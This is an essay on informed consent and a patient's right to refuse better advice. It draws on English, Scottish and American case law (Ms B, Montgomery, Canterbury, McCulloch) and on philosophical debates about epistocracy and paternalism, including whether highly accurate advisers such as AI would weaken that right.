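# Medical expertise, informed consent and the right to refuse better advice

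## Knowing better and having the right to decide

Informed consent requires a doctor to get a competent adult's permission before treating her. The permission counts only if she gives it freely and knows what matters to the decision. She may therefore refuse treatment that every doctor recommends. The doctors must then not give it, even though they understand her illness far better than she does and she may die without it. Most courts, doctors and philosophers accept this for medicine. It is much less clear whether the same reasons protect citizens who reject expert advice on public policy, including advice from AI systems more accurate than they are, because a vote also binds other people.

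In the *Republic* (489b–c), Plato argues against democracy by comparing rulers to doctors. A sick man has to go to the doctor, he says, and people who need governing should likewise go to someone able to govern. Hardly anyone now accepts either the political claim or the medical one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a central reason for rejecting the political claim, the wisdom of the many, does not count against the medical one. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 makes this reason precise: if voters choose between two options, judge independently, and are each more likely than not to be right, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

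In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem with 1,000 people who each have a 51 percent chance of being right, and says that a correct majority is almost certain. The probability is actually about 73 percent, and it takes some 10,000 such voters to reach 98 percent. Estlund doesn't rely much on the theorem, though, because voters who share a prejudice can all be wrong together and do worse than chance.

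Some people defend democracy by saying that many heads are wiser than one. In a hospital, that argument would favour the doctors over the patient. She is one person, usually without medical training, and they are several, sometimes with her family on their side. Yet she can refuse the treatment they recommend. Anyone who defends democracy this way has to explain why a single lay person may overrule several specialists.

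### From concealment to consent

Valid consent has three elements: information, voluntariness and capacity. The doctor must have told the patient what is relevant to the decision, the patient must not have been coerced or deceived into it, and she must be able to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision well enough for it to count as her own. Without such consent, any substantial intervention in the body of an adult with capacity is impermissible, even if it would benefit her or other people, and even if she agreed to it several times before changing her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside only cases of severe danger to third parties.

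For most of its history, medicine worked on roughly the opposite principle. Hippocratic advice told physicians to work while "concealing most things from the patient", to give orders cheerfully, and to reveal nothing about the patient's present or future condition. The encyclopedia places these lines in the Hippocratic Oath, but Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, observe that the Oath contains nothing about informing patients. Thomas Percival's *Medical Ethics* (1803), a model for the later English and American codes, mentions only once what doctors tell patients, in connection with gloomy prognoses. Percival advised informing the patient's friends, and the patient himself only "if absolutely necessary". The American Medical Association was still repeating this advice, almost word for word, in 1912. Katz and Holder conclude that informed consent is "a creature of law and not a medical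 prescription".

The law on consent to treatment began with battery, the civil wrong of intentionally touching someone without consent. A surgeon who operated without permission was liable even if the operation succeeded, and medical need was no defence. The case usually quoted is *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York. Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Doctors found a lump and, by her account, told her that they could identify it only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination, but told the house physician, a night nurse and the doctor who gave the gas that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, the surgeon removed a fibroid tumour. She developed gangrene in her left arm, which her witnesses attributed to the operation, and lost some of her fingers.

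Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and there is no time to obtain consent. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants, so any wrong was theirs alone. The doctors had contradicted her story, and the court took it as true only for the purposes of the appeal. In *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, Lombardo (2025) found from the hospital's archive that her story was almost certainly true. Hospital officials knew this, but followed a policy, by then more than thirty years old, of denying liability in every malpractice claim.

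In this period, according to the LSU Law Center, a surgeon needed the patient's permission and had to explain the proposed operation, but did not have to mention its risks. That changed in California in 1957 with Justice Bray's opinion in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. A jury had awarded Martin Salgo $250,000 for malpractice, which the trial court cut to $213,355. The appeal court reversed the verdict because of legal errors, but *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* recounts that its opinion brought the term "informed consent" into the law. The new idea was that a doctor must volunteer the important risks and alternatives, but the sentence that introduced the term also allowed the doctor "a certain amount of discretion" in discussing risk. Three years later, the court in *Natanson v. Kline* based the duty on "thorough-going self-determination" and added that a person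 of sound mind may forbid even life-saving surgery.

Katz and Holder think that judges promised more than they delivered. Most American courts treated a failure to inform as negligence and judged it by what other doctors customarily disclosed. This was not a demanding test, because doctors were used to saying little. A patient who had suffered no physical injury could recover nothing for being denied a choice. Their account covers the first two decades after *Salgo*. Since then, American, English and Welsh courts have come to rely much less on the professional standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and consent has become the core of bioethics.

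The order in which these rights appeared matters for the comparison with politics. The right to refuse came first, and it did not depend on the patient knowing anything. Nobody had to settle whether Schloendorff or her surgeon was right about the tumour to say that he had wronged her. The duty to inform came half a century later, to make the patient's consent meaningful.

### Why expertise is not yet authority

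Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy, which people often blur when they talk about the right to rule. A state can have enormous power without having either. Authority is the moral power to put other people under a duty by commanding them. Commands are legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. If a tax law gives people no moral duty to pay, the state lacks authority in that case, and it acts illegitimately if it jails people for not paying when it would be wrong to do so.

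Rule by those who know better he calls epistocracy, and *Democratic Authority* breaks the argument for it into three steps:

1. The truth tenet: there are standards, independent of any voting procedure, by which political decisions are better or worse.
2. The knowledge tenet: some people, relatively few, know those standards better than others do.
3. The authority tenet: their superior knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over the rest.

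Epistocracy can take a milder form than rule by philosopher-kings. John Stuart Mill wanted to give every adult a vote and better-educated adults several votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund treats this scheme as the harder one to argue against.

Estlund grants the first two steps, though democrats are often tempted to deny one of them. If no political decision is better than any other, then people who campaign for civil rights laws because they believe the laws would be more just are deeply confused about what they are doing. Anyone who thinks that some citizens judge political questions much worse than others has already accepted the knowledge tenet, which doesn't require anyone to have perfect knowledge or the public to agree on who the wiser people are.

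He rejects only the third step, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Inferring that someone who knows better is entitled to rule commits what he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he tests the inference on religion. If whoever knows best what should be done may make and enforce the laws, then we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether they are correct. Almost nobody believes that, and replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument.

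He uses medicine as a contrast. He says it makes good sense to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to perform procedures on us "comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise". If that's right, Plato's own example counts against him, because the sick man who goes to the physician has chosen to go and can leave.

Estlund thinks superior knowledge could justify political power only if all reasonable people, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to that knowledge, and he doubts that they could. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, objects that this requirement doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. A more basic challenge is that expertise does sometimes seem to create a duty to obey. Viehoff (2016), who also rejects epistocracy, describes in *Authority and Expertise* a man who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot carry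 out the resuscitation himself, but he can direct another passenger. The passenger has a duty to try to save the man if doing so is only a small burden, and the best way to do it is to follow the doctor's orders. She therefore ought to do what he says because he says it, whether or not she has consented to his authority.

This seems correct, so the slogan "expertise never confers authority" is too strong. But in this example the doctor has authority over the helper, who already had a duty to rescue. It doesn't follow that the doctor has authority over a conscious patient who refuses his help.

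Viehoff does not extend his argument for obeying experts to politics, for a reason that depends on facts that could change. Obeying an expert helps a person only if she can pick out the expert more reliably than she can answer the question herself. She can often do this with doctors by checking where they trained, how many malpractice suits they have fought, and how their patients fared. Political authority also involves moral judgments about which ends are worth pursuing and who should bear the burdens, and she can test an adviser's record on these only against her own considered view of the same questions. People who disagree about justice will therefore settle on different experts, and no single expert will acquire authority over most of them. An adviser with a long, public and nearly spotless record on factual questions would weaken this argument as it applies to facts, but much less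 as it applies to moral judgments.

Some epistocrats give up the authority tenet. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Caplan's blog, presents an argument that concedes that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, and claims only that some citizens' ignorance or unreasonableness justifies denying them power over others. Similarly, a patient who lacks capacity loses the final say over her treatment. But the medical test is a threshold, so a patient who can understand and weigh her decision well enough keeps the final say, however much more her doctors know.

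### Overriding someone for her own good

Paternalism is interference with a person for her own good, and philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism by the kind of choice it overrides. Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are substantially uninformed or involuntary. Suppose a man misunderstands a simple medical fact and so refuses a safe, urgent operation that would spare him a moderate disability, and there is no time to correct him. Operating on him anyway would be soft paternalism. It might be defensible on the view of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary". Hard paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice, as when doctors force a transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds and knows she may die without it.

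The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that current medical practice forbids strapping even the mistaken man to the bed. This fits poorly with the most popular explanation of the patient's veto, respect for autonomous choice, because a refusal based on a mistake isn't autonomous in the usual sense. Either the practice is wrong, or the veto rests at least partly on something else.

The encyclopedia lists seven possible grounds for the consent requirement: protection from harm, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, trust in medicine, ownership of oneself, freedom from domination, and personal integrity. Better advice affects these grounds very differently. According to the argument from protection, patients usually judge their own good better than doctors do, and care about it more. This argument is strong against an overconfident doctor but weaker against a very good adviser. The encyclopedia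 already considers patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had.

The argument from bodily integrity doesn't depend on how accurate doctors are. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin remarked that he could move out of a house that his architect had got wrong, but not out of his body. This argument applies less readily to politics, because most laws don't intrude on anyone's body. Freedom from domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, fits politics at least as well as medicine, but it doesn't easily explain why consent is still necessary where doctors are closely supervised.

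Estlund treats the two kinds of refusal differently. If a woman refuses to be touched, others may not touch her, and an owner who wrongly refuses to lend his car may still keep it. Refusing to come under someone's authority may protect a person less. If a man owes his neighbour a morning's help clearing out her garage and wrongly refuses to work under her direction, Estlund argues that he still has a duty to follow her instructions, though she may not force him to. So although Estlund starts from the doctor's need for consent, he does not give citizens the same veto as patients. Which reasons for the patient's veto also protect citizens, and which would still hold if the adviser were almost never wrong?

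## Ms B and the ventilator

In February 2001, malformed blood vessels in a woman's spinal cord bled, and she lost all movement below the neck. The English courts call her Ms B. She was 42, a social worker who had risen to head of department. Within days she could breathe only with a ventilator, which pumped air through a tube in her windpipe. An operation in March restored only her speech and some movement of her head. She asked her doctors to switch the ventilator off, but they still had not done so when she sued in January 2002. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), she became the first competent patient in the United Kingdom to win the right to have a ventilator turned off.

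Her right depended on decisional capacity. In April 2001 two of the hospital's psychiatrists found that she had it, and she and the staff agreed that she would have three days to say goodbye to family and friends. Within days, one psychiatrist amended her report, the other did the same, and the hospital called off the preparations. While she officially lacked capacity, Ms B agreed to try rehabilitation. On 8 August an independent psychiatrist found her competent. The hospital accepted this, but its doctors would not turn off the ventilator.

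The staff offered her "one-way weaning" instead. In ordinary weaning, staff gradually reduce the number of breaths the machine supplies so the patient's body gets used to breathing again, and they raise the number if she can't manage. In the one-way version, they would never raise it. Ms B had less than a 1 percent chance of breathing unaided, so the programme would almost certainly have killed her over about three weeks. Switching off the machine would have killed her in hours. As she understood the offer, it did not include painkillers. She told the court that she would have been "waiting to become septic". The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, concluded that the plan seemed designed to help the staff and not Ms B.

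Butler-Sloss took Ms B's evidence in a side ward of the intensive care unit in March 2002. Both anaesthetists who testified thought Ms B competent, though one said she felt she was being asked to kill her. The hospital's barrister argued that a year in intensive care, anger at her treatment and total dependence on others might have eroded Ms B's capacity. The barrister also argued that she had wavered, because she had felt relieved the previous April when the staff called off the preparations. Ms B answered that she was relieved to put off the goodbyes and had never wanted to take back the decision, and the judge believed her.

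The hospital's best evidence came from a spinal surgeon, whom the judgment calls Mr G. In his 1984 research, several patients who had said soon after their injury that they wished to die were later grateful that their doctors had ignored that wish. He thought Ms B could not make a fully informed decision until she had experienced rehabilitation and then life outside hospital, which might take two years. He conceded that his study included nobody who still needed a ventilator after going home. Butler-Sloss called his view "probably excellent advice" for most paralysed patients, but pointed out that, as a rule of law, it would prevent anyone from refusing rehabilitation until they had gone through it. People often have to make grave decisions without having experienced the consequences.

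Tom Sensky, a psychiatrist who examined Ms B at the request of the Official Solicitor, thought the doctors should have assessed her ability to make the decision instead of judging the decision itself, which they could not endorse. She understood her condition very well but, unlike them, thought that living with it was worse than dying.

On 22 March 2002 Butler-Sloss ruled that Ms B had had capacity since 8 August and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully since then. The judge awarded damages of £100, according to The Independent's *Miss B*, and the Christian Medical Fellowship (2002) put the hospital's bill for costs at £55,000. The Fellowship accepted that a competent patient may refuse treatment, but objected to the implication that the hospital had a duty to arrange for someone to switch off the ventilator. The judgment does impose that duty, though not on any particular doctor.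 Doctors who cannot bring themselves to carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will. A professor of intensive care had already offered Ms B a bed. She moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator, and she died on 29 April.

### Refusing without a reason

Ms B explained her reasons well, though the law did not require her to have any. Ten years earlier, in *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson of the English Court of Appeal had said that an adult's right to choose exists whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". He named only one possible exception, a choice that might kill a viable foetus, and left that question open.

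Yet the same judgment allowed doctors to treat a woman who had refused. T was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she developed severe pneumonia after a road accident. She was in pain and on pethidine, a narcotic, when she told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion. She had just spent time alone with her mother, who, unlike T, was a devout Jehovah's Witness. The staff thought she would never need blood and told her so. A doctor said that other fluids were available, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her. Then her baby was stillborn, she became critically ill, and her father and boyfriend went to court.

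The trial judge held that T had made a valid refusal but that it did not cover an emergency she had never imagined. Lord Donaldson would have gone further and found that drugs, pain and her mother's influence meant she had made no binding decision. He added that a graver decision requires more capacity, that doctors should resolve doubt in favour of preserving life, and that a refusal fails if it rests on a false assumption. These rules protect patients from being held to words they did not mean, but they also give a hospital many ways to find fault with a refusal it dislikes, which is roughly what happened to Ms B.

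The right is also narrower than the word "autonomy" suggests. Leslie Burke had a degenerative brain disease that would eventually stop him from swallowing, though he would probably stay competent until shortly before his death. He feared that doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and stop feeding him through a tube. In 2004 a judge declared that Burke's own wish to be fed settled what was in his best interests. Dyer (2005) reported in *Court rules in favour of GMC's guidance on withholding treatment* that doctors worried patients could then force them to provide futile or harmful treatment.

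The Court of Appeal set the declarations aside in *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005). The judges said that doctors may not lawfully treat a competent patient who refuses, but they don't have to provide a treatment because she demands it. Doctors use their expertise to decide which treatments would benefit the patient and offer those, and she may choose one or refuse them all. Burke would still get his feeding tube, because a hospital that accepts a patient must take reasonable steps to keep him alive. A doctor who deliberately ended his life by withdrawing it against his wishes would have "no answer to a charge of murder".

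### Doctors make mistakes

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers one reason for giving her at least a veto. Mill argued that an adult cares more about her own welfare than anyone else does, and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better. When society interferes with conduct that concerns only the person herself, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Doctors can easily make this mistake, because they learn little from their training about what a particular patient wants from her life.

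This is an argument from fallibility, and its strength depends on how often doctors are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors override 1,000 refusals by competent patients. The doctors count as right if the treatment turns out better for the patient than her refusal would have, judged by what she cares about.

| Doctors are right | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes caused | Patients who lost the decision |
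|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 99% of the time | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100% of the time | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding the patients does more good than harm even in the top row. A defender of the veto can reply that forcing the wrong treatment on someone is worse than letting her refuse the right one. Suppose it is ten times as bad. Then at 80 percent accuracy, the 200 mistakes caused count as 2,000 and outweigh the 800 prevented. At 99 percent, the 10 mistakes caused count as 100, against 990 prevented. In general, if a wrongly forced treatment is *k* times as bad as a mistaken refusal, overriding does more good than harm once the doctors' accuracy exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), which is about 91 percent for *k* = 10. At 100 percent, overriding causes no mistakes, so this defense fails whatever the value of *k*.

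Doctors who are "right 99 percent of the time" may be right much less often when patients refuse, and the table should use their accuracy in those cases. Suppose a doctor's recommendations are right for 9,900 out of 10,000 patients. If 50 of the 100 patients for whom he is wrong refuse, and so do 50 of the other 9,900, he is right in only half of the cases where patients refuse. Patients who refuse may know something the doctor doesn't. The fallibility argument can therefore still apply when the adviser is very accurate, even if it is software that diagnoses better than doctors. But the argument weakens as advisers become more accurate in the cases where patients refuse, and it no longer applies if the adviser is always right.

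That argument would have been risky for Ms B. Nobody disputed her prognosis, so her doctors could be wrong only about whether she would come to value her life, and Mr G gave some evidence that they were right. He testified that most such patients find life worth living once they are back in the community. This was weak evidence about someone who would never leave a ventilator, and patients who are glad to have survived can't show what those who died would have thought. But Butler-Sloss did not need to decide whether he was right, because she held that when a patient has capacity and the relevant information and refuses treatment, the question of her best interests is "irrelevant".

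### The decision is hers

The last column of the table is the same however accurate the doctors are, because 1,000 people have still lost a decision about their own bodies. According to the autonomy argument, this loss is what makes overriding patients wrong, even when the patients are mistaken. Mill made this argument too. He thought a person's own way of living was best "because it is his own mode", and not only because he was likely to have chosen well.

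DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, treat autonomy both as one part of a good life and as the ground of a right to decide, and quote Joel Feinberg's remark that self-rule requires "a right to err". They also hold that rights are very important but not absolute. If enough benefit can outweigh a right, and better doctors make the benefit more certain, then doctors' accuracy affects whether a patient may refuse. To keep her veto equally strong however accurate her doctors are, one has to say that no benefit to the patient herself may outweigh her refusal. The English courts do say this, but it is a stronger claim than that autonomy is valuable, and it needs its own defence.

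The philosopher David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, draws a similar distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation. A person is sovereign over a matter if she has the final say about it, and non-alienated if her life fits her own deepest values. For Ms B the two coincided. She had thought about her refusal for months and worked out how to reconcile it with her Christian faith.

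Non-alienation and sovereignty conflicted in T's case. Her words were a refusal, but her father testified that she would take blood rather than die, and the trial judge found her faith shallow. Non-alienation therefore favours the transfusion, while sovereignty favours whatever she actually decided, if she decided anything. Lord Donaldson sided with sovereignty on this point. He said doctors may ask what a patient meant her refusal to cover, but may not override it because she would have changed her mind in the new circumstances, which "would be simply to deny his right of decision". They may consider what she would probably have wanted only where there is no valid decision, as one part of judging her best interests.

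A good enough adviser could protect non-alienation. If a doctor knew T's values better than she could express them while in pain and on pethidine, he could give her the treatment that fitted them. *How nudging upsets autonomy* identifies something that would still be missing, which is a life that fits her values *because* she had the say over it. So the only part of the autonomy argument that holds however accurate the adviser is concerns sovereignty and whatever value depends on it.

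Sovereignty also explains why doctors may not operate by force on the man who refuses surgery because he misunderstands a medical fact, even though the surgery would spare him a disability. If what matters is that he has the final say over his body, it doesn't matter that he has used that authority badly. Mill's view seems to point the other way. He thought a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The man in the hospital doesn't want to be disabled either.

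The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback of this answer. If "autonomy" just means the area in which a person has the final say, it can't also explain why some things fall inside that area and others don't. A doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without asking has hardly wronged him, but one who examines his testicles without asking has wronged him seriously, though neither has interfered with his plans. Something other than autonomy has to explain the difference. Lord Donaldson's rule about false assumptions also shows that English law does not fully accept sovereignty. If the patient is still competent, the doctors can correct his mistake and ask again. If he has since lost capacity, a refusal that depended on the mistake no longer binds them.

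### Conly's case against the final say

Sarah Conly, a philosopher, thinks that sovereignty isn't worth what people lose by it. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she draws on psychological research into how people defeat their own purposes, for example by giving too little weight to the future and assuming that bad luck will happen to others. Telling them the facts often doesn't help, as smoking shows. She argues that respecting people doesn't require treating them as more rational than they are. The state may therefore coerce them if doing so serves their own long-term ends, works, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and is the most efficient way to get the result. She would ban cigarettes. This is hard paternalism, because many smokers know the risks and smoke willingly.

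Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised nudges with Richard Thaler, replied in the *New York Review of Books* that coercion is blunt and that people's tastes and situations vary widely. A ban that helps most people will hurt some whose choice was sound. This is a good objection to most actual bans, but it is the fallibility argument again, and it would not apply to an adviser who could tell the people a ban would help from those it would hurt.

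A second reply is that Conly's argument covers only mistakes about means. Conly wants to help people reach their ends, not replace them with better ones. Ms B had made no mistake about means. She wanted a recovery that nobody could give her, and preferred death to life without it. Her doctors disagreed with her about ends. Conly's argument could apply to her only if the ends that count include those she would have acquired after two years of rehabilitation. That would extend the argument considerably, since doctors could then override a patient for the sake of a future self with different values.

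Neither reply covers a patient who is wrong about means and whose doctors know it. The argument for letting her refuse has to be that taking a product off the shelves is different from putting a tube into someone who is telling you to stop. I think most people who accept Conly's ban on cigarettes would still refuse to hold a competent woman down.

 

### The body, trust and other people's power

The two cases differ because of bodily integrity, the idea that a person's body is off limits to others in a way that her shopping is not. This idea also explains the outcome of *Burke*, since declining to provide a treatment a patient has asked for does not enter her body as forced ventilation does. It explains less well why doctors must tell her things, or why curing an unwilling patient with a magic wand would still seem wrong, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from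 the philosopher Dan Brock.

Preserving trust is another reason to respect a patient's veto, but it can be only part of the explanation. If hospitals treated competent people by force, others might avoid going to hospital, however good the treatment was. Yet forcing treatment on someone would be wrong even if nobody could ever find out, and it would wrong her, not just the future patients it might scare off.

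Non-domination best fits the months after August 2001. The hospital agreed that Ms B could decide, then left her dependent on people who would not act on her decision. She told the court that she respected any doctor's right to say "I personally will not do it", but was angry at not being allowed to reach one who would. This refusal also affected how she saw the hospital's advice. She decided against trying rehabilitation partly because she thought that, once she was in a unit, it would be extremely hard to get the ventilator withdrawn if she had not changed her mind. A psychiatrist called by the hospital interviewed her and believed she would consider going if she could be sure of the final say, though she told Sensky that she had discussed it only in case the court ruled against her. If the first psychiatrist understood her correctly, the hospital would have been more likely to persuade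 her to take its advice if it had first accepted that she could reject it.

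## Nadine Montgomery's delivery and the division between facts and values

Ms B and her doctors agreed about what would happen to her but disagreed about whether the life ahead of her was worth living. That suggests a simple way to divide medical decisions, with doctors predicting the outcomes and patients deciding how much each outcome matters. British judges came close to adopting this division after Nadine Montgomery's delivery went badly wrong.

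Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with much of the extra weight on the shoulders, so the shoulders may stick in the mother's pelvis after the head comes out. This major emergency, called shoulder dystocia, happens to 9 to 10 percent of diabetic mothers. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was large but did not mention this risk or discuss a caesarean section.

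McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia because lasting harm was rare. According to the figures before the court, when a diabetic mother's baby gets stuck, the risk of injury to the nerves of its arm is about 0.2 percent, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord is below 0.1 percent. McLellan testified that if she mentioned shoulder dystocia, most women would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan said she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically.

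On 1 October the baby's shoulders stuck when half his head was out, and McLellan needed 12 minutes to free him. The lack of oxygen gave him cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and a nerve injury paralysed one arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both.

The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim. They applied the professional practice test, or *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Expert witnesses had accepted McLellan's silence. A doctor had to answer specific questions about risk, but the courts decided that Montgomery had only expressed general worries.

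The UK Supreme Court reversed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, in which two of its judges, Kerr and Reed (2015), wrote the main judgment. They pointed out that the patients who know least about a risk need the information most and are least able to ask for it. They held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell the patient about any material risk of the recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and the judges cited an Australian patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other. They kept exceptions for emergencies and, within narrow limits, for information whose disclosure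 would seriously harm the patient's health.

To get damages, Montgomery also had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if warned of the risk. The trial judge had not believed her. But McLellan had said she kept silent because any diabetic woman who knew the risk would ask for a caesarean, and the Supreme Court accepted this as evidence that Montgomery would have chosen one. Montgomery received £5.25 million after a 16-year legal fight, according to the New Law Journal's *End of "medical paternalism"* (2015).

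Kerr and Reed left it to medical experts to establish how large a risk is. Medical expertise cannot settle whether a patient should run that risk, because patients disagree about how much length of life matters compared with its quality, or how much pain they would put up with to keep their looks. The judges added that if the profession set the standard for disclosure, courts would approve differences in what doctors disclosed that came only from how much they respected their patients.

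Lady Hale agreed with them but went further, saying she thought McLellan's remark about women's interests sounded like a view that vaginal birth is morally better. That may be unfair, since a caesarean is major surgery and Hale had read only extracts from the evidence. But if McLellan had a medical objection, she could have explained it to Montgomery and tried to persuade her.

An American court had drawn much the same line in 1972. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had severe pain between his shoulder blades, and the neurosurgeon William Spence recommended removing part of a vertebra. By Spence's estimate, about 1 percent of these operations lead to paralysis. He did not tell Canterbury this, and when Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed,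 and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. The cause was still in dispute at the trial. Spence said mentioning the risk might put patients off surgery they needed, or upset them enough to spoil its results.

In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Robinson (1972) wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, which sent the case back for a new trial. He thought what a doctor must disclose depends on what the patient needs to know to decide, not on what other doctors usually say. "Medical facts are for medical experts," he wrote, but a jury can judge without an expert whether a risk would matter to a patient.

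Robinson did not apply this to damages. A patient in Canterbury's position also had to show that a *prudent* person, properly informed, would have refused the treatment. Robinson had a good reason for this, since an injured patient's account of what he would have chosen is influenced by what happened to him. But a patient with unusual values may then get no damages, because the court has replaced the doctor's values with those of an average person. The British judges instead asked what Montgomery herself would have done.

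### Predicting outcomes and ranking them

The American ethicist Robert Veatch called the mistake these judges were correcting the "generalization of expertise". In his 1973 paper of that name, he criticised the assumption that someone with technical skill in a field is also an expert on the value judgments that come up in it. A surgeon knows roughly how many patients will die during an operation, but her training does not teach her whether that risk is worth taking for a better chance of being alive in five years.

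Estlund accepts that some people know better what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. Veatch instead denies that the doctor knows better, because what should be done depends partly on a ranking of outcomes that medicine does not supply.

In the 1970s, the better treatment for operable lung cancer could depend on how a patient ranked the possible outcomes. Surgery offered better odds of living five years than radiation did, but some patients died from the operation itself. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them very reluctant to risk immediate death. When they combined these attitudes with the survival data, they found that radiation was the better choice for several of the patients.

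McNeil and Pauker published a set of survival figures in a 1982 study with Harold Sox and Amos Tversky, and these make it possible to work through the choice. Out of 100 patients:

| Treatment | Survive the treatment | Alive after 1 year | Alive after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that deaths fall evenly between these dates and that everyone alive after five years lives exactly ten more. Then surgery gives an average of 6.2 years of life and radiation 5.1. A patient who cares equally about every year should have the operation. But all of surgery's advantage comes after the fifth year, and radiation is very slightly ahead over the first five.

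Now suppose a patient cares less about each year than about the one before it. In the next table, her first year counts in full, and each later year counts for a fixed percentage of the year before it.

| Weight of each year compared with the last | Value of surgery | Value of radiation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.23 | 5.07 |
| 80% | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| 70% | 1.94 | 1.99 |

The treatments are equally good at a weight of about 75 percent. Given a choice between two years of life for certain and a coin toss between dying now and living another fifteen years, the patient at 70 percent would take the two years, while the patient at 80 percent would take the toss. Neither has made a medical mistake, and more data about tumours wouldn't show which of them was right. A doctor who recommends surgery to both because it has the better five-year survival has given one of them bad advice.

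Doctors also shouldn't assume that all patients dread the operation. In the experiment reported in *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies* (2023), respondents chose between hypothetical lung-cancer treatments that differed in five ways. More than half always picked the treatment with the best chance of being alive after five years, so the usual statistic, five-year survival, measures what they care about. The rest were willing to trade some of that chance for something else, and a doctor has to find out which kind of patient she has.

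This argument for giving patients a say holds even when doctors have their facts right. The two patients would still need different treatments if the survival figures were perfect. The argument would be much weaker only if doctors or software could also predict how a patient would rank the outcomes.

### Who draws up the list

The division assumes that the patient starts with a list of treatments and the risks of each. Somebody has to draw up that list.

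Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into a Scottish hospital twice in the spring of 2012 with chest pain. He had fluid around his heart and possibly pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac that surrounds it. When a cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, saw him on 3 April, he told her he had no pain. She did not prescribe or mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, which are a standard treatment for pericarditis. He went home on 6 April and died the next day because the fluid had compressed his heart.

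His family argued that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) sets out the experts' views. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe the drugs even to patients without pain, because the drugs reduce the fluid. Another saw no clear benefit for a patient without pain, and pointed to McCulloch's history of stomach trouble, which the drugs can make worse. The trial judge considered both views reasonable.

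The UK Supreme Court (2023) ruled against the family. It held that the professional practice test still determines which alternatives are reasonable. In the court's example, ten treatments are possible, and each has the support of some responsible doctors. If a patient's doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees with her, she must tell him about those four but need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer them.

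Some of the court's reasons are good. A drug that is standard for most people may be dangerous for a patient who takes another medicine, and it is hard to see what he would gain from hearing about it. A doctor who describes every conceivable treatment may confuse her patient. The judges also worried that doctors would have to discuss options they thought unsuitable, but Labinjoh had done that herself. She talked to McCulloch about draining the fluid with a needle, which she did not consider a reasonable option for him, and advised against it. He already knew about the procedure from his first stay in hospital, and nothing suggests that the conversation put her in an impossible position.

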